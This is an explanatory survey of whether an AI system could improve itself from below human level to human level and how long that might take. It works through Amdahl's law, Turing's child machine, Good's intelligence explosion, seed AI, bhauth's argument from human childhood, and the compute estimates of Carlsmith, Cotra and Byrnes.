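# Self-improvement from below human level to human level: whether AI can do it, and how fast compared with a human childhood

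## The question and its first answers

In artificial intelligence (AI), bootstrapping is a process in which a system uses its abilities to gain greater ones. A human child does something similar: a newborn can do no intellectual work, but about twenty years later can hold down a skilled job. Nobody knows whether a machine that started below human level could make comparable progress without people doing most of the work, or how long it would take, and published answers range from minutes to never.

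"Human level" means performance equal to a competent adult's, either on one task, such as chess, or across most intellectual work. The dispute about speed mainly concerns the broader sense, since a program can play chess at master level and be unable to do anything else.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

Self-improvement is any process in which a system's own outputs or decisions cause lasting gains in its abilities. This covers at least three different activities, and an estimate of speed for one may be useless for another.

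The most familiar form of self-improvement is self-training, in which a system learns from its own attempts. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and what a network can do depends largely on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron acts on the next. Training sets these weights. The network produces an output, a scoring rule measures how far it fell short, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Usually people supply the examples, but in self-training the system generates its own by, for instance, playing a game or attempting a proof. Something checks the result, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor whatever worked, while the code and the learning algorithm stay as people wrote them.

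In self-modification, the system changes that code or the method by which it learns, and so may learn better afterwards. In successor research, the system does the job that AI developers do now, which is to run experiments, design a new system and train it to replace the old one. This would improve the system's successors more than the system itself, since a successor need not keep any of its weights.

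The speed of each activity depends on different things. Self-training takes as long as the attempts and the weight updates. Self-modification also has to wait until the system finds a change worth making, and a weak system may never find one. Successor research needs experiments, chips and, as long as machines can't do the work alone, human researchers.

### Serial speed and parallel capacity

A computer can outpace a brain by taking each step faster, which is serial speed, or by taking many steps at the same time, which is parallel capacity. Parallel capacity is easier to buy, because a developer with more money can add processors. But extra processors help only with work that can be split up, not with serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before. Training a network involves both kinds. Within a single update, a thousand processors can each handle a share of the examples,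 but the next update has to start from the weights that the last one produced. Schooling is also partly serial, so twenty teachers cannot get a child through twenty years of education in one year.

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, worked out what the serial part costs. He observed that bookkeeping operations, which apparently had to run in order, made up 40% of the instructions that computers executed in ordinary use. Designers of a special-purpose machine might halve that share, he thought, but would hardly cut it to a third. It followed that extra processors could never raise the speed by more than five to seven times. Amdahl gave the argument without a single equation. The formula that now carries his name, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, set out in an equivalent form, is

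S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

where p is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel, N is the number of processors, and S(N) is the speed-up, the original time divided by the new time.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of a twenty-year education could run in parallel. Ten processors would give a speed-up of 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, and cut the education to a little under four years. A thousand processors would cut it to just over two years, and a billion would hardly improve on that, because the serial tenth would still take two years. To fit the whole twenty years into one day by parallel hardware alone, the serial share would have to be smaller than about one part in 7,300. Faster serial steps would also help, which is why estimates of how quickly a machine could reach human level depend so heavily on whether they assume more parallel hardware or faster serial steps.

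John Gustafson, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, thought that people were misusing the law. His group had run three physics programs on 1,024 processors and measured speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021, although 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial. For a problem of fixed size, the formula allows only about 110 to 200. The group achieved more because it had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, which mostly increased the parallel part. Gustafson argued that computer users nearly always do the same, keeping the running time constant and asking for a bigger calculation.

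Gustafson's reply is sound for physics simulations, but it applies less well to speeding up a machine's childhood, because reaching adult ability as soon as possible looks more like a problem of fixed size. His kind of scaling would let a machine learn far more in the same time, rather than the same amount sooner. It would shorten the childhood only if a wide range of simultaneous experience could replace a long sequence of lessons.

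### Turing, Good and a disputed forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He estimated that writing the program by hand might take sixty people fifty years, even if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead building a child machine, a simple program that would reach adult ability by being taught. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could imitate it easily.

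The teaching would rely partly on rewards and punishments. The machine would become more likely to repeat whatever had just preceded a reward, and less likely to repeat what had preceded a punishment. Turing pointed out that if a pupil has no other source of information, the amount it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments the teacher gives, so the machine would also need a language in which to take instructions. He had tried the method on one child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success.

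Turing assumed as a first approximation that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He also noted that the parts of a 1950 computer most like nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He treated this factor of a thousand as a "margin of safety" that would cover losses of speed elsewhere, and did not conclude from it that the machine could finish a twenty-year education in about a week. One obvious reason not to draw that conclusion is that a machine taught by a human has to wait for the teacher, who talks at the same speed however fast the machine is.

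Turing's machine does not raise itself either. A teacher educates it, and an experimenter improves the design by building one child machine, seeing how well it learns, and trying another. Turing compared this search to evolution and expected it to go faster, since an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a remedy. In the terms used above, this is successor research done by people. He seems to have thought that human children depend on others in much the same way. Quotewise, a quotation collection, attributes to him the remark that an isolated man develops no intellectual power and must absorb other people's techniques "during the first twenty years of his life".

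Fifteen years later, the statistician I. J. Good took up the question of hardware in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper is famous for its claim that a machine far surpassing every human intellect could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". To get a machine to that point, Good relied, like Turing, on teaching. He expected the machine to contain a large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, and he thought its instruction would resemble a child's. He proposed linking the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of each connection, and reinforcement would sharpen the tuning. Except for the use of radio, this is close to the modern picture of weights and training.

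Good expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, which would give them a speed advantage over the brain of "say a million". That advantage alone would shorten a twenty-year childhood to ten and a half minutes, but Good did not draw this conclusion because he also considered the brain's parallelism. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons working at the same time. A single processor that handled them one at a time, with one operation each, would need five billion steps to match one step of the cortex. The number of simultaneous brain operations that one processor must do in turn is the serialisation factor. Even with its millionfold speed advantage, such a processor would run 5,000 times slower than the brain, and its childhood would last 100,000 years. Good did not calculate the figure in years, but he concluded that an ultraintelligent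 machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel".

Good thought it "just possible" that ultraparallel working would prove unnecessary. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may spend much of its activity doing the same thing several times over in case some cells fail. A computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. The gap between ten minutes and 100,000 years therefore depends on how much of the brain's activity its learning requires, which nobody could measure in 1965.

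Good's predicted dates were too early. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found a guess Good made in 1962. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby. They would educate the baby machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger one. Good gave 1978 as the date for all this. By 1970 he had moved the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. In his scheme, human engineers take the machine from lizard to baby level and human teachers take it from there to adult level, so the machine contributes only after it has reached adult level.

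The best-known early statement about a machine that teaches itself is attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who disowned it. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's article in *Life* magazine in November 1970, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist within three to eight years. The machine would then begin to educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Many of the other researchers Darrach consulted thought fifteen years was a safer guess for the machine's arrival.

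Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and in a later interview he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser, who collected the denials, also found errors in the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelt the name of the robot he was describing, and supposed that it could roam the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. The passage is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but it shows that the idea of machines rapidly educating themselves had reached a mass readership by 1970. Even taken at face value, it gives no estimate of how long a machine would take to improve itself from below human level to human level. The few months are for going from the level of an average adult to genius, and the three to eight years before them are a guess at how long people would take to build a machine of average adult intelligence.

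### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, addressed the climb to human level in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", where "recursive" means that each improvement can help the system find the next. Such a program might start far below human level, as what he called a "complete but imbecilic mind", and its designers would use whatever intelligence it had to build the rest.

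Yudkowsky thought the program could be useful before it equalled a human programmer. Optimising compilers, which translate code and speed it up, already improved on human work in their own small domain because they never got bored and ran through simple steps very quickly. He contrasted neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with chips that execute billions of steps in sequence. An AI would have to use some of that serial speed to imitate the brain's parallelism, as Good's arithmetic implies. But simple, routine thinking needs less parallelism and might run orders of magnitude faster than the AI's more demanding thought. He added that with enough hardware or optimisation, even the AI's full intelligence might run substantially faster than human deliberation.

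Yudkowsky was much more guarded about the early part of the climb than his later reputation might suggest. He wrote that there is a chicken-and-egg limit on using an AI's intelligence to build the AI. A weak system can understand only small pieces of itself, and can improve them only where programmers have supplied a clear measure of success, so at first nearly all the progress comes from the programmers. He also declined to extrapolate from the accelerating growth of human culture. Culture grew because brains that were already powerful, and roughly constant, worked on an expanding stock of knowledge. A seed AI begins with a very weak improver, so he concluded that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

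Shorter accounts have tended to leave out Yudkowsky's caution. *Seed AI* (prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, 2020), a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a program that would probably start with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own source code, without human intervention, until it reached human level or beyond. According to the entry, no such program was known to exist. Yudkowsky thought people had to solve a good part of the problem of general intelligence before self-modification would help at all. How large a part is still in dispute, and this determines how much of the improvement the machine would have to make on its own.

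### Four views

Present-day estimates fall into four groups. Some writers argue from human childhood that if slow neurons can learn enough in twenty years, much faster hardware should get through the same learning in somewhere between minutes and a day. Others count the operations a brain performs from birth to adulthood and estimate that computers would need months to years to perform as many. Sceptics, including J. Storrs Hall in a 2007 analysis, doubt that a system can improve itself very far, or that anyone can speed up the process much. The fourth group expects progress to take years of ordinary AI research, with people and machines sharing the work and machines doing more of it as they improve.

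## The argument from childhood and its estimate of minutes to a day

The estimate of minutes to a day comes from *AI self-improvement is possible*, a May 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer bhauth on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. bhauth argues that people improve themselves from sub-human to human ability as they grow up, that a machine could do the same, and that electronics would make the process much faster. Few readers seem to have worked through the details. In *I'd also take $7 trillion*, from February 2024, bhauth remarked that people "didn't seem to appreciate this that much", and one reader explained that the earlier post's title had made it look like another summary of existing arguments.

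### What a long childhood might buy

According to bhauth, humans take longer to reach adulthood than any other animal. Years of dependence are a large evolutionary disadvantage, so there must be a strong reason for them. Horses are bigger than people and reach full size sooner, so the reason cannot be body growth. Apparently the brain needs the time to develop. Children first learn to move their limbs and then learn increasingly abstract tasks, each building on abilities they already have.

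Extra depth can hardly explain why humans take longer to learn than other animals. Human brains could well be slower to train if they had many more layers of neurons than animal brains, but signals would also take longer to cross those layers, and human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of the same size. Children are also slower than young animals to learn even walking and running. Brain size doesn't seem to be enough of an explanation either. Elephants and dolphins are fairly intelligent, but human-level intelligence did not develop gradually in several unrelated species, as bhauth would expect if evolution only had to enlarge brains or add layers.

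Another possibility is that people learn by trial and reward as animals do, but with better hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses for a neural network, such as its layout or the size of each weight adjustment. Better settings might make learning slower at first but more successful in the end. But bhauth points out that exceptionally able adults were, on average, quick children, and that network designs with the best final performance generally do better early in training too. If better hyperparameters explained the gap between humans and animals, human infants should be ahead of young animals, but they are behind.

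According to bhauth, the only explanation left is that people use self-improvement for some things that most animals learn through direct reward. The genome would specify an initial set of brain systems, which would then build or reshape more capable ones. In the terms used above, this is mostly self-modification, because one part of the brain changes how another part learns. Each stage would amplify small genetic improvements in the initial systems. That would explain why the step from early apes to humans brought a much larger gain in intelligence than the step from early mammals to early apes, despite far less genetic change. This comparison is also bhauth's reply to the objection that self-improvement soon levels off. Hall reported in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that sceptics call the hope that it could continue indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy".

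### Explanations missing from the list

An argument by elimination is weaker if the true explanation may be missing from its list. Suppose a reader reserves a 10% chance for other explanations and divides the rest equally among depth, better settings and self-improvement, so that each starts at 30%. If the evidence rules out depth and better settings, the probability of self-improvement rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If the reader had reserved 50% for other explanations, the same evidence would raise it to only 25%.

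There is reason for considerable doubt about the argument from childhood, because childhood may be long for reasons other than self-improvement. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on a very similar puzzle, observes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes seem to have converged on similar limits of intelligence, which humans have apparently far exceeded. It turns for an explanation to Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, which attributes human abilities largely to culture, the skills and knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. On this account, a child needs a long time because it has so much to learn from other people, and it would need that time even if no part of its brain ever improved another. A machine going through the same development would also need access to the culture. There are physical explanations too, such as a commenter's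 suggestion that a baby born with a more developed brain would endanger its mother.

The case against better settings is weak because it uses differences among humans to draw a conclusion about differences between species. In the comments, bhauth acknowledged that humans develop more slowly than other animals, but cleverer people do not develop more slowly than other people. This could mean that humans have a different learning mechanism. It could also mean that the human design trades early speed for final ability, and that quick children have a particularly good version of it.

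Training artificial networks can involve such a trade. Large weight adjustments often bring rapid progress that levels off early, whereas small adjustments take longer and give a better final result. In the same exchange, bhauth gave a theoretical reason to expect the opposite, which is that a design that offers training more good routes to a solution should both learn faster and get stuck less often. That is plausible for the layout of a network, but it does not cover the size of the adjustments, which bhauth also counts among the hyperparameters.

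Another difficulty is that bhauth defines self-improvement partly by contrast with direct reinforcement learning. Copying a parent and following an instruction are not direct reinforcement learning either, so evidence that children do more than respond to rewards falls well short of showing that one part of the brain redesigns another.

### Monitors in the brain

The post also makes an argument that does not depend on the length of childhood, based on the observation that simpler brain systems seem to monitor conscious thought and can overrule it. In bhauth's example, Alice is trying to lose weight but eats a box of cakes put in front of her, although she consciously does not want to. Her hunger system is short-sighted, since it overrides her only when food is within reach, but it must have access to what she knows, because cakes she knew were plastic would not trigger it. Ben, a student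 who would rather call a girl he likes than do his homework, tells himself that good grades will make her more likely to date him. Some process registers that he does not really believe this, and he still can't concentrate. People can also deceive these monitoring systems, as smokers do when they trick themselves into smoking less.

If the monitors exist to keep behaviour in line with goals that evolution built in, they are useful only as long as their own goals drift less than those of the systems they monitor. Their goals might drift less because the monitors are almost entirely innate and learn very little. Alternatively, the brain might contain a chain of systems that generate other systems or modify themselves, with the monitors earlier in the chain or less free to change. The monitors seem too adaptable to be innate, and drugs such as heroin can alter them lastingly. This evidence favours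 the chain. Generating new systems makes evolutionary sense only if the new ones are more capable or adaptable than the old, and the monitors do seem much less capable than the thinking they monitor. The conclusion is that less capable brain systems build more capable ones, which would be bootstrapping from below human level.

The weak point is the word "or" in the description of the chain. A monitor that changes less than conscious thought would also keep its goals, even if it had built nothing. Innate circuits combined with ordinary learning may also achieve more than bhauth allows. *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, another LessWrong essay, proposes that the genome hard-codes only fairly simple things, such as a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward, and the general plan of the brain's learning systems, and that human values and biases come out of the learning.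 On this account, a fixed circuit would reward Alice for eating sweet food, and ordinary learning would teach her to tell real cake from plastic. Her hunger would look adaptable and well informed, although no simple system had built a more capable one.

### Five ways to manage a network

To show what the self-improvement might involve, bhauth lists five things a managing system could control in a neural network. Machine versions of all five existed by 2023, and the post describes human behaviour that resembles each.

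| What the manager controls | In machines | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | A network adjusts another network's learning rate during training | Treating a bad experience as a rare accident and learning little from it |
| Connections between subsystems | Mixture-of-experts designs send each input to a few specialised subnetworks | Calling up the skills for a familiar game when starting a new one |
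| Training targets | Distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another | Adjusting a skill to resemble one from a different activity |
| Weights | Hypernetworks generate the weights of another network, and neuroevolution mixes weights from several | Copying an existing skill as the starting point for a new one |
| Tools | A language model searches a database or runs code that it has written | Using notes or a calculator |

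The post's main human example combines several rows. John is learning a new game. Someone tells him to pretend he is playing a game he already knows, while mixing in some other activity, and he improves rapidly. In bhauth's interpretation, John's brain copies the network for the old game, trains the copy on the new one, and nudges it towards the outputs of the network for the other activity. Nobody has observed these operations in a brain. This example of self-improvement also includes a teacher, since the useful advice came from another person.

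*a case for the least forgiving take on alignment* similarly claims that people who hear a description of a new game can work out how to play it without reward or trial and error, even imagined trial and error. One reader objected that this probably underestimates animals. If animals can also learn this way, the abilities in the table do less to explain why only humans have such a long childhood.

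bhauth acknowledges that the machine versions had a mixed record. Networks that controlled learning rates did no better than simple formulas, and hypernetworks were hard to get working, though at least one recently succeeded in generating three-dimensional shapes. Distillation worked well, but researchers decided what to distil and when. Programs have since taken over some of these decisions. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents, programs that write software, which edit their own code. The agents produce a tree of modified versions, and the search favours the branches that score best on programming tests, on the assumption that these will also lead to better modifications later. But rewriting an agent's code is closer to giving a network better tools than to changing how the network learns, which is what bhauth believes children do.

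The post also argues that a suitable learning process must exist. Its premise is that over short periods the brain behaves like an artificial network with one weight for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. Some pattern of weight changes must therefore be enough to give an artificial network of the same size human-level intelligence. This follows if the comparison is right, but it doesn't help find the pattern.

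A follow-up from June 2023, *self improvement executors are not goal maximizers*, addresses that difficulty. A designer can build a system that does a task, a system that builds that system, or a system that builds the builder. The last may be easier to specify in some ways than the first, bhauth thinks, but the designer can't just state the final goal and must specify behaviour that leads to a good builder. In humans, evolution did this work, and the twenty years of a childhood don't include the time it took.

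Even a working design might stop improving too early. Self-improvement tends to change a system's goals along with its abilities, and in *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, also from June 2023, bhauth suggested that this drift limits human intelligence. Beyond some point, in evolutionary terms, the harm from altered goals would have outweighed the gain in ability. bhauth also raised the possibility that the initial design fixes how deep self-improvement can go, which might hold AI near human level. But a fixed depth could just as well stop a badly designed machine below human level.

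### Reconstructing the estimate

The post compares the speeds of neurons and electronics. Nerve signals mostly travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electrical signals in wires are about a million (10^6) times as fast. A synapse delays a signal by about half a millisecond, and a transistor can switch more than ten million (10^7) times as fast. Based on human development, bhauth then expects bootstrapping to take "from 5 minutes to 1 day for a fully parallelized system", and says to multiply this time by the serialisation of the processing. The post does not show how bhauth reached this estimate, so the calculations below are a reconstruction and may differ from bhauth's.

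Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so finishing in five minutes would require a speed-up of about 2.1 million, and finishing in a day would require about 7,300. The ratio of signal speeds is the same as Good's millionfold advantage, so it again gives ten and a half minutes, while the ratio of switching speeds gives about one minute. Five minutes falls between these results, so the lower end of the range probably comes from raw hardware speed. A day is about 140 times longer than the signal-speed result and 1,400 times longer than the switching-speed result, so the upper end presumably includes a generous margin for inefficiency.

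The machine would need a margin of speed because a transistor does much less than a synapse. To imitate a neuron, a processor has to multiply each incoming signal by a weight and add up the results, and each multiplication requires many transistors to switch in sequence. For a five-minute childhood, the machine would have to do the work of each half-millisecond synaptic delay in 0.24 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or about one clock tick of a processor running at four billion ticks per second. A one-day childhood allows 68 nanoseconds, or about 270 ticks. Half a millisecond may be too short a unit, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A unit of five milliseconds would make both allowances ten times longer. Even then, a five-minute childhood would leave hardly any time for arithmetic, but a one-day childhood looks conceivable on purpose-built hardware.

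The advantage in signal speed also shrinks if the signals have further to go. A nerve signal at 100 metres per second crosses ten centimetres of brain in a millisecond. An electrical signal a million times as fast takes a microsecond to cross a machine hall 100 metres long, so the crossing is only a thousand times quicker. If every step of the computation had to wait for such a signal, twenty years would shrink to about a week.

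### Experience at high speed

In bhauth's estimate, the machine would go through the whole childhood in order, with every step faster, including the serial ones. Amdahl's law therefore does not limit the estimate in the way that it limits a plan to divide a childhood among many processors. But this works only if experience arrives faster too. At a speed-up of 2.1 million, the learner would live through 24 days of subjective time in each second of clock time. At 7,300, it would live through two hours. A human teacher could not hold a conversation with such a pupil, and physical objects would seem almost motionless to it.

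Nearly all of the machine's experience would therefore have to come from text, recordings or simulations, which a computer can supply at high speed. Even a little contact with the real world would take up most of the total time. If the machine needed one hour with real people or objects for each week of a human childhood, that would add 43 days.

The machine would also have to learn as much from each experience as a child does, and the post gives reasons to doubt that existing systems could. Language models train on far more text than a person can read in a lifetime, yet in 2023 they were still much less capable than people in many ways. Models have become far more capable since then, but they still need far more text than a person does. For bhauth this is encouraging, because it means better algorithms are possible and AI has a lot of room to improve. But a machine without those algorithms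 could not reach adult ability on twenty years' worth of human experience, however fast it ran. A newborn can do very little, but it already has a human brain's capacity to learn. The estimate applies to a machine that is like a newborn in both respects, so it doesn't include the time a weak learner would need to become a good one.

### The effect of serialisation

By "fully parallelized" bhauth appears to mean a machine that can do at once everything that a brain does at once, which gives it a serialisation factor of 1. A machine with fewer processing units has a higher factor. If s is the speed-up of a fully parallel machine and k is the serialisation factor, the time needed is

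T = (20 years / s) × k

The post does not suggest a value for k. The table uses 1,000 as an illustration.

| Basis | Speed-up (s) | Time if fully parallel | Time if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | 10,000,000 | 1 minute | 18 hours |
| Lower end of bhauth's range | 2,100,000 | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Signal speed | 1,000,000 | 10.5 minutes | 7.3 days |
| Upper end of bhauth's range | 7,300 | 1 day | 2.7 years |

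With this factor, "5 minutes to 1 day" becomes 3.5 days to 2.7 years. The machine loses its advantage when the serialisation factor equals the speed-up, which is 7,300 for the one-day estimate and 2.1 million for the five-minute estimate. Above that factor, the machine would grow up more slowly than a child. With Good's figure of five billion, for a single processor that imitates the whole cortex, five minutes would become about 48,000 years and one day nearly 14 million years. The factor for a real machine depends on how many operations a brain performs at once and on how many chips a developer can afford to perform them.

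## The estimate from a lifetime of computing: months to years

The serialisation factor is hard to estimate directly, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a machine would have to copy. A simpler calculation avoids the problem. It takes the total number of operations a brain performs between birth and adulthood, and divides by the number a machine can perform each second. If C is the total, N the number of chips and r the useful operations per second from each chip, the time needed is

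T = C / (N × r)

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. The total for a whole childhood is called lifetime compute, and the central estimate is 10^24 FLOP. A few hundred modern chips take months to perform that many operations.

### How much a brain computes

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating the answer. He gave most weight to counting events in the brain. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it can match the brain with 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

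Carlsmith also made estimates by scaling up from artificial networks that do the work of the retina or visual cortex, by calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and by considering how much information the brain sends between its parts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. He stressed that the science was far from settled.

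These figures are for a computer that already has the right software and plenty of fast memory, and memory may be the harder requirement. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might become "transformative", which meant roughly that it would raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%. She used Carlsmith's rate to calculate how much computation a brain does on the way to adult ability. She supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. A twenty-year childhood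 would need 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the difference hardly matters, since Carlsmith's range of rates gives totals from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

### Cotra's factor of 1,000

Cotra's "lifetime anchor" is the hypothesis that training a transformative system takes about as much computing as a human childhood. She did not expect machines to be quite that efficient, so she multiplied the total by about 1,000, which gave a median of 10^27 FLOP and a long tail of higher values. She called the factor somewhat arbitrary, but she had several reasons for choosing a large one.

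One reason was that artificial networks need so much data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. An inefficiently designed network that is ten times too big also needs about ten times as many operations per second and has to train for longer. Cotra also cited a brief comparison of technology with nature, in which human products typically took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thought training was more like manufacturing. Finally, babies may be born with some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language. Programmers would have to find a way to build this in, or the machine would need extra training to catch up.

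Even with the added factor, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only about 5%. She saw two ways it could be true, and both seemed unlikely to her. A transformative network might need only a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power and learn from feedback that arrives within seconds, or a brain-sized network might learn from far fewer examples than any existing network needs. When she extrapolated from existing networks instead, her median estimates ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

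She also argued from the behaviour of companies. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP in 2019 and cost around a million dollars. Many firms could have spent hundreds of times as much. If that were enough to build a transformative system, she reasoned, one of them would probably have done it. She therefore ruled out totals below 10^23 FLOP and discounted those up to 10^27, which removed about 30% of the probability from the anchor's range. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her forecast from all her hypotheses combined was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

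### Byrnes's brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with an interest in neuroscience, thought Cotra had dismissed the anchor too quickly. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he assumed that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is fundamentally different from the ones that train current neural networks. He also assumed that people are capable of understanding the algorithm, although nobody does yet, and that somebody will work it out before another kind of research produces transformative AI.

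When a reader objected that the argument depended mostly on its assumptions, Byrnes answered that he was only showing what would follow from them. Even if each of the four assumptions is likely, they may be unlikely to all be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%.

If they are true, though, much of Cotra's case for the factor of 1,000 fails. The amount of text GPT-3 needed is evidence about algorithms like GPT-3's, but a machine that learned as a brain does should need about as much data as a brain. The argument from companies fails too, because a firm can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered, however much it spends.

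Byrnes also thought the comparison with manufacturing counted the same inefficiency twice. A brain uses about 20 watts, while a computer performing 10^15 FLOP per second would use about 200 kilowatts, by his rough figure for the chips of the time. Carlsmith's estimate therefore already makes the computer 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human products are generally worse than natural ones would give 200 megawatts, which Byrnes considered absurd.

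His own guess was that the factor would be far below 1 after a few years of work to make the algorithm efficient. Copying the brain neuron by neuron may waste computation. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, some circuits of neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing activity round in a loop, and a program could replace thirty simulated neurons and their connections with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

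The reply about data is sound, but it follows almost directly from assuming that the machine has the brain's algorithm. It largely doesn't answer Cotra's point about babies, because a newborn has both a way of learning and whatever evolution has wired in beforehand. Byrnes addressed that point in 2023 in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He accepted that human intelligence depends on some fine tuning, but thought a small team of programmers could reproduce that tuning by trial and error. How long that takes depends on whether they can learn what they need from small, quick experiments or have to run complete artificial childhoods.

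### A childhood in 140 days

Byrnes estimated the length of one training run from AlphaStar, which trained for 14 days on about 10^23 FLOP. Ten times as much computing on the same hardware would take 140 days. In that time the learner would get about thirty years of experience, or roughly 80 seconds of experience per second of training.

In this estimate, people supply the algorithm and most of the lessons. The machine is therefore closer to Turing's child machine than to a seed AI, and it improves itself only through self-training.

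The estimate depends heavily on the total computation assumed. AlphaStar's hardware delivered about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the 140-day estimate could become anything from a day and a half to 38 years. With Cotra's factor of 1,000, the same machine would need 380 years, and a developer who wanted a result within a year would need at least 380 times as much hardware.

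Dividing by ten also assumes that a brain-like algorithm can run on many chips as efficiently as AlphaStar did. Byrnes worried about this because chips spend time sending data to each other. The research group AI Impacts had compared brains with supercomputers by how fast they can pass messages around a network. By that measure, the best supercomputers of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time. If that speed were the limit, a machine's childhood could take decades.

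Byrnes thought the measure was misleading because it assumes that each message goes to a randomly chosen part of the network, which in a large machine is nearly always on another chip. Most connections in the brain are short. If 400 chips shared the work, each would cover a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would stay inside it. A long nerve fibre often branches only near its end, so a single message between chips could serve many synapses. Byrnes estimated that these two effects would reduce the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. He said he wasn't an expert on parallel computing, but his reasoning about short connections seems right for a machine of a few hundred chips.

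His other worry was that a machine might need real-world experience. If it needed 30,000 hours of handling objects and talking to people to reach human level, and several copies could not pool what they had learned, which is disputed, those hours would take nearly three and a half years, however fast the chips were. Byrnes considered this scenario very unlikely. He expected videos, books and virtual environments to provide nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end. People who have lived only in the real world quickly learn to get around in virtual reality, and he thought the transfer would probably work in the other direction too.

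That may be true of moving around, but it is less obvious for conversation. Even at 80 times human speed, far slower than in bhauth's estimate, a one-hour lesson would last more than three days for the learner, so a human teacher could not keep up. Another program could keep up, if it were already good enough to teach.

The 140 days are for a single run, and Byrnes expected the whole project to take longer. About seven years passed between AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made neural networks popular, and GPT-2, the first billion-parameter example he mentions, in 2019. Developers of a brain-like algorithm would inherit many of the tools and skills from that period, so he allowed three to six years to turn a crude program into an industrial one. He expected one or two full training runs and many smaller experiments, and thought training might add less than five years. He called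 it "plausible", meaning a probability above 25%, that developers would go from understanding the algorithm to having trained, transformative systems in less than ten years.

### Byrnes's later estimates

In the 2023 post, Byrnes lowered his estimate of the computing needed. He argued that Carlsmith had been too cautious, and that 10^14 FLOP per second was more than enough to run a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time could do this at human speed. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a billion seconds of experience takes 10^23 FLOP, which AlphaStar's hardware could supply in 14 days.

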